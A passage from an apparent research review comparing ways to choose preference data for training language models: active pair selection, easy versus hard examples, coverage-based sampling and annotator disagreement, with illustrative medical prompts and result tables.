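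Reward models also learned more slowly, needing about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the whole dataset. Random selection did well, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that variety helps a reward model more than large gaps do. This seems plausible, since a reward model has to score all kinds of answers.

The advantage for policies also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length, random selection gained 0.166 and DRTS gained 0.181. That difference is about the size of the typical variation between seeds, although random selection needed a large dataset to get that close.

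DRTS also needs bad answers to choose from. In a separate test, it gained 0.112 with answers from all 30 models but only 0.017 with answers from the 15 largest. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest and 0.090 with a mix of the five largest and five smallest. A company that takes all its answers from its own best model is probably closest to the case with the 15 largest.

DeltaQwen's result is a reason for caution about spending expert time on pairs where one answer is much better than the other. It trained the best policy in the table without any labels, by assuming that the larger model's answer was better. When the gap is large, a cheap labeller can usually see it, and the expert adds little. Pairs like the one with the second fentanyl patch are the exception, because the gap is large but only someone with medical knowledge may see it. The larger model isn't guaranteed to give the safer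 answer in such cases, and the experiment doesn't test them separately.

None of the nine rules chooses prompts. Every prompt gets one comparison, and Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection and human labels to future work. Their results can help the team decide which answers to compare for a given prompt, but not whether to pick contested, high-stakes or ordinary prompts.

The same limit applies to an even larger reported saving. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) needed fewer than 20,000 simulated human choices to match a policy trained conventionally on 200,000. Their system at Google DeepMind uses uncertainty to decide which two answers to compare, but it takes the prompts in random order. It also updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts, whereas the conventional method collects all its labels on answers from the starting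 model. The tenfold saving therefore reflects both better selection and answers from a more up-to-date model. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving with a million labels, but this is an extrapolation because they had only 200,000 training prompts.

### Letting the algorithm choose prompts

An experiment that did include prompt selection found no consistent benefit. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new answers as it learns. Their method first keeps the prompts for which the policy's answers are most unpredictable, as measured by entropy. From the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the widest reward gap according to the policy's own DPO scores.

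This kind of entropy doesn't match any of the three meanings of "hard". A request for a poem about the sea has high entropy because the policy could write thousands of different poems, and people may not care much which one they get. A question about opioid doses has low entropy if the policy gives the same dangerous advice every time. So the experiment shows that one convenient way of choosing prompts doesn't work very well, but it provides little evidence about contested or high-stakes prompts.

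Oh and colleagues measured how often each trained policy beat its starting version. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, AI judge and model, although many of the differences were within the noise. It did better in all six comparisons that used judges from the GPT-5 family. On general instructions with GPT-5 as the judge, the policy's win rate was 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection, so active selection left the policy no better than its starting version.

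Active selection did prevent some collapses, but not reliably. On prompts about harmful requests, Gemma-2B trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks with one judge and 12.4 points with another. Losses varied widely between these runs because some collapsed and others didn't. With active selection, the average loss was never more than half a point. But on general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with both random and active selection under one of the judges.

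Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, which is fair when AI labels are so cheap. The objection is weaker when experts provide the labels, because the extra three minutes of computing would probably cost less than a single expert label.

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to modern models already having most of the knowledge they need and giving answers varied enough that they can learn the rest from random pairs. If so, larger models might benefit even less from active selection. But the researchers tested only one selection method and note that larger models may behave differently.

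Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, also choose prompts and pairs together, and they report consistent gains over random selection. In each round, they draw 1,000 prompts, have the policy write three answers to each, and pick 50 of the 3,000 resulting pairs. They calculate how training on each pair would change the policy's weights (the gradient) and favour pairs whose gradients point in directions that earlier labels haven't covered. This is close to D-optimal design with the policy's gradients as the features, but it leaves out the factor for how uncertain the outcome is. The method therefore aims to cover the ways the policy can change rather than the subjects people ask about.

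Lin and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. A competing rule that prioritises large estimated gaps did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2. The same reward model provided the labels and graded the results, on 100 prompts per task, so a policy could score well by matching that model's preferences. Lin and colleagues also note that differences between selection methods tend to shrink with larger models and, in line with the theory, with very noisy data.

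They also trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different parts of a dataset and tried the same three preference datasets on each copy. The dataset that gave one copy its best win rate gave the other its worst. If a team hopes to reuse its expert labels, those an algorithm picked for today's model may not suit the next one, whereas a random sample at least isn't tailored to either.

The gradient method resembles the D-optimal rule that Shen and colleagues tested on reward models. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with 10 answers each and compared eight rules for choosing from 20,000 pairs. Two versions of D-optimal design gave the most accurate rankings of new answers and varied least between runs, across three language models and two datasets. Rules that don't balance variety with uncertain outcomes in this way, such as picking pairs with predictions near 50% or with the largest estimated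 gap, were less stable.

D-optimal design worked better when Shen and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 125 labels than when they waited for 1,000. Retraining took little compute because they updated only a small network on top of fixed features. Retraining that often would mean eight short rounds of work for the team with 1,000 expert labels, with a new list of pairs for the experts each time.

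Comparing answers to different prompts also made each label more useful. That result may not hold when people do the labeling. A reward model can compare any two scores, but a doctor may have no good way to judge whether advice about opioids is better than a draft appointment letter.

Deliberate coverage has also produced modest gains. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a budget of 1,700 queries to GPT, which stood in for the human expert. They spread the queries out so that every candidate was as close as possible to a labelled one. They then used the labels to train a small AI judge, which labelled about nine times as many pairs for DPO. Spreading the queries out added 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with choosing them at random. The gain may be small because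 a random sample already covers the common kinds of prompt and the test is also broad.

### Why the results conflict

The most direct contradiction is about how large the gap between the two answers in a pair should be. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that pairs with the smallest gap worked best, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest gap. They had a Llama-3-8B model write eight answers to each prompt and used its DPO scores to estimate the gaps in the 28 possible pairs. The policy trained on small gaps kept improving over three rounds, while the one trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse. Zhao and Jun's theory also favours near-ties.

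Yang and colleagues' result conflicts less with *ActiveUltraFeedback* than it first seems to, because the "gap" in their experiment was the policy's own guess, and a poor one. The policy agreed with the reward model that supplied the labels on only 63% of the pairs with the largest estimated gap for each prompt, compared with 55% of the pairs with the smallest. All eight answers also came from the same model, so probably few of them were terrible. Melikidze and colleagues had answers from 30 very different models and built their ensemble on a strong existing reward model, and the large gaps their rules predicted were usually real.

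Labels on pairs with a large estimated gap may also be more useful early in training than later. Lin and colleagues suggest that early estimates are often wrong, so a label on such a pair can correct a serious mistake. Later, the estimates are usually right and the label only confirms them. This could explain why the large-gap rule did well in the first round on Llama-2 and badly afterwards. Yang and colleagues similarly attribute an earlier study's success with large gaps to its starting with an untuned model and very few labels.

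Random selection also differed between the experiments. Oh and colleagues drew random pairs from the latest version of the policy, so their baseline had the advantage of fresh answers. Asghari and colleagues compared their method with a conventional one that lacked this advantage. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a random pair could match a model with 671 billion parameters against one with half a billion, but it often matched two good models, which left plenty of room for a better selection rule to improve on random selection.

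The ranking can reverse depending on how success is measured. DeltaQwen produced the best policy and the worst reward model from the same pairs. Win rates can also be badly misleading. In one of the collapsed runs that Oh and colleagues describe, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing, and the AI judge still preferred the empty answers more than 70% of the time.

These measures also average over mostly ordinary prompts. If a selection rule found all ten dangerous prompts in the team's collection of 100,000 and fixed the answer to each, the average would barely change, so a rule that ignored them could score just as well. The experiments therefore can't show whether high-stakes prompts should get the expert labels, even where their results agree.

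The experiments also don't account for how long a label takes. Yang and colleagues count every label equally, though they acknowledge that some pairs are harder to judge. A doctor might reject the second fentanyl patch in seconds and then spend several minutes on two nearly identical answers. If close pairs take three times as long, the team can label only a third as many in the same time, which could easily cancel the benefit.

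Labelling more pairs in the early rounds may help slightly. With three rounds and a fixed total of labelled pairs, Yang and colleagues got a win rate of 13.5% by labelling more in the early rounds and 12.1% by labelling more in the later ones, with GPT-4 as the judge. With the reward model as the judge, the two schedules performed almost equally.

### One judge cannot disagree with itself

AI models supplied the labels in all of these experiments. Some had learned from human judgements, but each still applies a single set of preferences. If the AI labeller is asked whether the son should tell his father, it will favour one answer, and training will treat that answer as correct. Doctors disagree about this prompt, but the data contain no sign of their disagreement.

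Asghari and colleagues do add variation by drawing each simulated choice at random, with the Bradley–Terry probability. Two simulated annotators can therefore disagree, but only by chance, not because they hold different values. A selection rule that works well on this random noise might do badly when the variation has a pattern.

An AI labeller's uncertainty isn't a good substitute for human disagreement either. Melikidze and colleagues looked at the probabilities that their labeller gave to each rating from 1 to 5. When they let it reason before rating, it became completely certain of every rating for both answers on 88% of the prompts, though human opinion about those answers hadn't changed. They got better labels by switching the reasoning off. The labeller's choices then matched human choices 62.7% of the time on another set of comparisons. The mismatches include both the labeller's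 mistakes and cases where people disagree among themselves, so the team can't use that figure to identify contested prompts.

Active selection can make a judge's biases more harmful. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with AI judges that they have already calibrated on trusted data. Some bias remains, and active selection can increase its effect by changing which kinds of pairs get labelled. For example, if a judge slightly favours long answers, a pair that differs mainly in length may look very informative, but much of what its label reveals is the judge's preference for length.

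Du and colleagues subtract the information that a label gives about the judge's bias and choose pairs by the information that remains about human preferences. They tested this method with 17 AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The method must estimate the bias from limited data, and they show that errors in this estimate can turn its advantage into a disadvantage.

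*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies active selection to simulated control tasks, with synthetic labels in the main experiments. After a further test with crowd-sourced labels, the paper suggests that the crowd may have held several conflicting preferences, which its methods may struggle to capture, and it leaves the problem of multiple annotators to future work.

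An algorithm could also choose whom to ask when there are several annotators. Liu and colleagues describe a method that uses D-optimal design to select the conversation and the annotator together. A team using such a method might send the fentanyl pair to one palliative-care doctor and the question about the father to people in several professions. The experiments with AI labellers could not test this because they had no people with different expertise or values to choose from.

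## Experiments that compare easy, hard and broad training sets

A team can also choose its training set in advance instead of having an algorithm pick pairs during training. Researchers have tested this by selecting easy, hard or varied subsets of labeled datasets and training a separate copy of a model on each. Easy examples worked better in some experiments and hard ones in others, and one group found that variety mattered more than difficulty. Much of the conflict arises because researchers measured difficulty so differently that the same example can be hard in one experiment and easy in another.

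### Pairs that models learn late

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They trained four models with DPO, ten times each on different samples of UltraFeedback, and tracked 300 held-out pairs. For each pair they recorded the learned step, the point in training after which the model reliably scores the labelled winner above the loser. The models learned the pairs in a very similar order across all 40 runs.

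Tracking every pair through training takes too much computing, so the main experiments used a measure that needs less. Gao and colleagues split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and had it score the pairs in the other half. They did this three times, so every pair got scores from three models that had not been trained on it. A pair's difficulty is its average validation loss across those models. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the labelled winner, so a probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.22, 50% gives 0.69, and 20% gives 1.61. The average loss correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93.

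Leaving out the pairs with the highest loss helped all four models in the main experiments, on both UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner dataset. The easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in order of difficulty, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. The researchers' method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral-7B's win rate was 28.9% with Selective DPO and 12.5% with ordinary DPO on all the data. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 25.3% and 15.5%. These are the gains of 9 to 16 percentage points that Gao and colleagues report. Correcting for answer length reduces the gains to 12 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama, and the researchers acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers.

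Gao and colleagues think the hardest pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. In a test with three sizes of Qwen model, the best share of the data to keep rose from the easiest 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion one. They also tested whether the hard pairs had wrong labels, but swapping the winner and loser in the hardest 40% of pairs did not improve the policy.

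That swap is good evidence that the labels were not mostly backwards, but it can't rule out labels that were close to random, because reversing random labels leaves them random. Some of the "too difficult" pairs may therefore be ones on which careful judges would split, like the two answers about whether to tell the father. The result for model size is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Random labels shouldn't become more useful as models grow, although they might harm a larger model less.

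However, Selective DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Mistral-7B scored 14.5% when trained on the easiest half of the data, compared with 30.4% with ordinary DPO. Part of the drop occurred because the model often gave the right answer in the wrong format. But many of the hard pairs were about mathematics, so filtering by difficulty also removed much of the mathematics data. Keeping the easiest 60% brought the score back up to 28.6%.

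Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest DPO reward gap between the labelled winner and loser. This subset beat those from five other selection methods on four datasets, for training reward models and for DPO. It also beat the full dataset in more than two-thirds of the comparisons. They argue that if a model already favours the winner, a label changes it most when the gap is close to zero.

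The conflict is hard to explain because the two measures are almost the same. Validation loss falls steadily as the gap in favour of the labelled winner grows, so if one model supplied all the scores, ranking pairs by highest loss or by smallest gap would give the same order. Qi and colleagues also count a negative gap as smaller than zero, so their hardest pairs are those where the scoring model clearly prefers the answer that the labeller rejected, rather than near-ties. If that model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, the hardest 10% consists entirely of pairs where it prefers the rejected answer.

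One difference is which model scored the pairs. Gao and colleagues used versions of the model they were about to train, so a high loss meant this model had failed to learn the preference from similar data. Qi and colleagues typically used a separate model that had already had preference training. The model being trained may still be able to learn a pair that the separate model gets wrong. This could explain the conflict, but neither experiment tests it.

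### Wide gaps and consistent labels

Most comparisons of preference data, including one that used human labels, favour pairs with a wide gap between the two answers. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the data, used it to estimate the reward gap in each pair, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest gaps.

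With Llama-2-7B as the policy, keeping the 60% of pairs with the widest gaps worked best. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to the dataset's winning answers 89.8% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the best random subset and 80.1% for the full dataset. For two other models, training on wide-gap pairs beat the best random subset by 6 and 8 points. The filter also helped with DPO.

The measure does not depend on which answer the annotator picked. If the reward model scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one, the gap is wide and the pair counts as easy. Gao and colleagues would rank the same pair among the hardest.

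Lin, Lu and colleagues explain their result by the way datasets record opinion. Each pair in HH-RLHF has one label, which looks the same whether 95% of people would agree with it or 55%. They calculate that estimating the split on one pair to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels if opinion is evenly divided and 35 if it is 90–10. Collecting that many labels for every pair would be too expensive, so they keep the pairs for which a single label represents opinion almost completely. Their formal proof is weaker than this intuition, because it treats the reward gap and the split in opinion as unrelated and then uses the gap to estimate the split.

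They also had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each, and its verdicts were less consistent when the gap was narrow. All 12 verdicts agreed on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the widest gaps, but on fewer than 40% in the fifth with the narrowest.

Reward models trained on the filtered data picked the preferred response in new pairs about as accurately as those trained on random subsets, but with more confidence. Performance fell when the filter was too strict, usually when it kept less than half of the data, perhaps because the remaining pairs taught an oversimplified preference. The researchers kept the ratio of helpfulness pairs to harmlessness pairs fixed throughout, so the filter could not favor either kind.

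Some of the disagreement between experiments could come from poor estimates of the gap. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues addressed this by treating the scores of one reward model, the oracle, as the truth. They defined easy pairs as those with a large gap under the oracle, then compared easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. Easy pairs consistently gave better results, especially with small models, even when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute.

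This is the cleanest evidence for training on pairs with wide gaps, since it holds the definition of difficulty fixed across training methods. But an oracle, like a single AI labeller, can't reflect disagreement among doctors. Discarding pairs as too hard also reduces training but not scoring, because someone has to score each pair first.

Two other DPO papers also prioritise pairs with wide gaps. *Less is More* (2025) selects them to guard against noisy data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) splits UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap in an AI labeller's ratings and gets the best policy from the part with the widest gaps. It still uses the close pairs, but trains on the wide ones first.

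### Prompts that produce both good and bad answers

A wide gap describes a pair of answers, but the team also has to choose prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, proposed a measure for prompts that can be calculated before anyone labels the answers. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, five in their analysis, and an existing reward model estimates the chance that each answer would beat each of the others. The preference variance is the average squared distance of these chances from 50%. It ranges from 0, when every estimate is 50%, to 0.25, when every estimate is 0% or 100%.

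Suppose the policy writes five answers to the son's question and one of them suggests a second fentanyl patch. If the reward model predicts with certainty that this answer is worse than the other four, and scores those four equally, then four of the ten pairs contribute 0.25 each and the preference variance is 0.1. If the reward model has learned nothing about patches and scores all five answers equally, the variance is zero. It is also zero if the answers differ only on whether to tell the father and the model correctly predicts that people are evenly split. Despite its name, preference variance doesn't measure disagreement among people, so a contested prompt can score as low as one where all the answers are identical.

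Guo and colleagues prove that training on one prompt with DPO can change the policy by at most a constant times the cube root of the preference variance. Reducing the variance to an eighth therefore halves this limit. So a prompt with low variance can change the policy only a little, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a prompt with high variance will change it much or for the better.

In these experiments, training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance did at least as well as training on a random half in every comparison. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B had a length-corrected win rate of 36.2% with the top half and 34.9% with a random half, while Mistral-7B had 31.2% and 31.0%. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, the advantage was about 3 points for both models. Choosing prompts by preference variance also did better than choosing them by the widest gap between any two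 answers, with reward models of three sizes.

Training on only the top 10% of UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 37.0%, slightly above the full dataset's best result of 36.5%. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that test as human, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model. The result suggests that a team could skip many prompts on which the policy's answers are all alike. To find dangerous advice this way, the team would need a reward model that can already detect the danger.

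### When a program can check the answer

The strongest results for hard examples come from training on mathematics and logic puzzles with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. When a program can check the answers, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

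If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time produces both right and wrong answers in only about 34% of groups of eight. The share rises to 83% at a success rate of 20% but drops to 8% at 1%, so a nearly impossible problem is as useless as a trivial one. For a success rate of p, the average squared advantage is about p(1 − p), the same expression that appears in the Fisher information of a comparison. In a comparison, the uncertainty is about what an annotator would say, whereas here it is about what the policy will write, and the checker marks every answer reliably.

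Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, measured difficulty by how often the untrained policy failed a problem in 5 or 10 attempts. They then trained on the hardest 10% of the problems, the easiest 10%, a medium-difficulty 10% or a random 10%. The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy on new problems. Shuffled Objects puzzles require keeping track of items as people swap them.

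| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Shuffled Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results every time, but on GSM8K it beat training on random ones by only 1 to 5 points. The differences on Shuffled Objects are larger, but they come from training sets of about 12 puzzles, 10% of the 125 available. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out much weaker at GSM8K, gained 40.3 points from the hardest problems and 36.5 from the easiest. It got some of the easy problems wrong too.

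Pikus and colleagues tested the explanation by counting how often a group contained both right and wrong answers during training. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34% of training steps with the hardest problems and 4% with the easiest. Across models and subsets, this share accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the gains. They also report that only the hardest subset improved results on a 15-question mathematics competition, from 33.3% to 40.0%, or one more solved problem.

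These results are more compatible with the case for wide gaps than they appear. A problem that the policy fails four times out of five is hard by success rate, but a right answer and a wrong one to that problem have the widest possible reward gap, so the pair is easy to judge. Wibisono and colleagues may therefore favour some of the same prompts when they choose "easy" pairs for GRPO. Preference variance would also be high for such a problem if the reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

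An expert's work also covers more attempts when the answer can be checked automatically. Once someone has established that the answer to a problem is 42, a program can mark thousands of attempts, whereas a preference label covers only one pair of responses. No such check exists for whether to tell the father that he is dying, and training harder on that prompt won't create one. The question about the patch is closer to mathematics, because a doctor could write a rubric that forbids suggesting a second patch.

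Pikus and colleagues present their method as a way to save on annotation, but they need the correct answer to every problem in the pool to measure difficulty. A team that had to pay for those answers would spend its budget before choosing the hardest 10%. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) instead trains a model to predict which questions will be useful as training proceeds, and picks some questions at random to keep the data varied.

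### Larger budgets favour harder examples

The best difficulty can also depend on how much training data the team has. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate reference answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by the length of its reference solution, after checking that another model solved problems with longer solutions less often. They sorted mathematics problems into seven bands by solution length, from under 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) to between 16,000 and 20,000, and drew training sets of 1,000 to 128,000 problems from each band.

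For any amount of data, accuracy rose with the difficulty of the training problems up to a point and then fell. The best difficulty was higher for larger training sets, and a stronger model could use a wider range of difficulties. In a separate test, removing the hardest tenth of the data helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. Removing the easiest tenth helped only when the training set was large.

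Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to two sources of error. The generalization gap comes from having too few examples to learn the training problems properly. It grows as the training problems get harder and shrinks with more data. The extrapolation gap comes from training on problems unlike those in the test. Harder training problems reduce it as long as the test contains hard problems, but more data of the same kind doesn't.

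As a toy example, suppose that the generalization gap is d/√n and the extrapolation gap is 1/d, where d is the difficulty and n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the total is d/100 + 1/d, which is smallest at a difficulty of 10. With 160,000 examples, it is d/400 + 1/d, and the best difficulty is 20. These formulas are invented, but the best difficulty will rise with n whenever more data reduces how much difficulty widens the generalization gap and leaves the extrapolation gap unchanged. The researchers prove an upper bound that contains both gaps, but they note that the bound doesn't show that the generalization gap grows with difficulty. They support that claim with experiments.

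Those experiments used artificial arithmetic problems with a known number of steps. A model trained on easy problems got better at easy ones and worse at hard ones. A model trained on a small number of very hard problems got worse at everything, including problems as hard as the ones it trained on.

This agrees with the small-budget theory of Hacohen and colleagues, who also recommend starting with easy examples. It's less clear what this implies for 1,000 expert labels. The experiment's smallest training set was that size, which would favour easy examples, but a model learns far more from a full worked solution than from a single preference label. Long solutions and close comparisons are also difficult in different ways. The two answers that differ by a few words about the father are hard to compare, even though both are short and easy to understand.

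### Where breadth wins

*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) also used supervised fine-tuning, and compared difficulty with coverage directly. It used five measures of difficulty, including how poorly the model predicted an example (its perplexity) and how much the model's confidence in the answer varied during training. For each measure, the study trained models on subsets ranging from the hardest 1% to the hardest 75% of the data, and compared the results with those from random subsets of the same size.

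On three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and everyday situations, random selection was often the best method and always competitive. To find out why, Pandia and colleagues grouped the training examples by similarity and measured how closely each subset's mix of groups matched the full dataset's. Random subsets always matched best. Across all the methods and subset sizes, greater mismatch was associated with lower accuracy (correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't prove that poor coverage caused the lower accuracy, since a subset of very hard examples differs from a random one in other ways too.

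They then built a method that selects examples only for coverage. To choose 2,500 examples, it sorts the dataset into 2,500 groups of similar examples and draws one at random from each. On the multiple-choice questions, this worked about as well as random selection. That makes sense for data with a narrow range, because a random sample already covers it well.

The method did better on Tülu 3, a training mixture that covers many subjects and tasks. Pandia and colleagues used 50,000 examples from it and tested the trained models on MMLU, hard reasoning problems (BBH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

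| Test | Share of data | Coverage | Random | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5% | 62.6 | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 25% | 62.6 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| BBH | 5% | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.5 |
| BBH | 25% | 48.4 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval | 5% | 31.8 | 36.5 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 40.2 | 37.5 | 45.9 |

Across all five subset sizes, coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. Most of the wins on MMLU and BBH were by about a point. Selecting for difficulty could lower scores by much more than that. With 1% of the data, training on the examples with the highest perplexity gave a BBH score of 11.5, compared with 47.4 for random examples. Choosing the hardest example within each group didn't help either, and it lowered scores at small subset sizes.

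Drawing one example per group gives a different kind of breadth from random sampling, because small groups get as many examples as large ones. This could help with rare prompts, but only if the grouping separates them from common ones. Suppose the team sorts its 100,000 prompts into 1,000 groups. If the ten dangerous prompts form their own group, the team is certain to label one of them. If they share a group with 90 ordinary questions about medicines, the chance is 10%, about the same as with a random sample of 1,000 prompts.

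### Equal numbers, unequal costs

Like the active-selection experiments, these comparisons measure training sets by the number of examples, not by their cost. In the experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a solution in the hardest band is more than 16 times as long as one in the easiest. If experts had to write the solutions, a fixed budget would buy far fewer hard ones, so easy problems would compare more favorably than they do at equal numbers.

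The researchers also began with finished datasets, so most of them could use information that a team choosing what to label wouldn't have. Selective DPO and the method of Qi and colleagues require labels showing which answer won. Lin, Lu and colleagues used gaps from a reward model trained on the whole labelled dataset. Calculating preference variance requires only a reward model from another source. A team can group prompts by similarity without labels, though Pandia and colleagues used reference answers as well as prompts to form their groups.

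The direct evidence for coverage therefore comes from imitation, not preference labels. The preference experiments offer some indirect support. For example, mathematical skill fell under Selective DPO, and performance declined when Lin, Lu and colleagues filtered too strictly. Because a team can choose prompts and response pairs separately, it can cover a broad range of subjects and still use pairs with wide gaps between the responses.

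None of the experiments described so far selected prompts on which people were known to disagree. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, HH-RLHF has one human label per pair, and the mathematics problems have a single right answer. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) examined how reward models perform when annotators agree more or less about the training pairs. The pairs were summaries, and in one pair each summary got 11 votes. Such an even split may only mean that the two summaries are about equally good.

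| Study | What counted as hard | Training method | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss on the labelled winner, from versions of the model to be trained | DPO | Easiest 50–81%, more for larger models |
| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative gap in favour of the labelled winner, usually from a separate model | Reward model, DPO | Hardest 10–15% |
| Lin, Lu and colleagues | Small gap in either direction | Reward model with reinforcement learning, DPO | Widest 40–60% |
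| Wibisono and colleagues | Small gap under an oracle | Reward model, DPO, GRPO | Easy pairs |
| Guo and colleagues | No difficulty measure; ranked prompts by preference variance | DPO | High-variance prompts |
| Pikus and colleagues | Frequent failure on a checkable problem | GRPO | Hardest 10% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Long reference solution | Supervised fine-tuning | Harder problems as data grows |
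| Pandia and colleagues | Five measures, including perplexity | Supervised fine-tuning | Coverage on mixed data; coverage or random on narrow data |

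## What repeated labels reveal about contested prompts

Few public preference datasets show which prompts are contested, because developers usually collect one label per pair or publish only the majority vote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained each annotator's labels for two large datasets. They studied how often annotators disagreed, why, and whether reward models could detect the disagreement.

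### How often annotators disagree

In the first dataset, MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,461 response pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. Each person could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In the second, HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the helpfulness of both answers in about 12,000 pairs, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

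A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly about it, which excludes pairs where everyone was close to indifferent. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

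Weighted kappa is a broader measure of agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. It was low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release excluded the pairs with the most disagreement, so anyone training on that version would have seen unusually little disagreement.

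Experts also disagree with each other. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts on a MultiPref pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. About a quarter of all MultiPref labels are ties, so many of these mismatches are probably between a tie and a preference. Even so, one expert's label is a poor predictor of another's.

These figures don't show that 39% of prompts are contested, because some annotators may have skimmed and others may have missed a factual error.

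### The arithmetic of repeated labels

Suppose people are evenly divided over which of two answers is better. Three annotators picked at random will all agree 25% of the time, and five will 6% of the time. If 90% of people prefer the same answer, three annotators will be unanimous 73% of the time and five 59% of the time. Three matching labels are therefore weak evidence that most people agree, and one dissenter among five is weak evidence that the prompt is contested.

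The team with 1,000 expert labels could spread them in several ways. The table shows how many contested and uncontested prompts would end up with a 3–2 vote, assuming that opinion is split evenly on the 10% of prompts that are contested and 90–10 on the rest.

| Plan | Prompts covered | Contested prompts covered | Contested prompts with a 3–2 vote | Other prompts with a 3–2 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
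| One label each | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Five labels each | 200 | 20 | 13 | 15 |
| Two labels, then three more if they differ | 379 | 38 | 14 | 17 |

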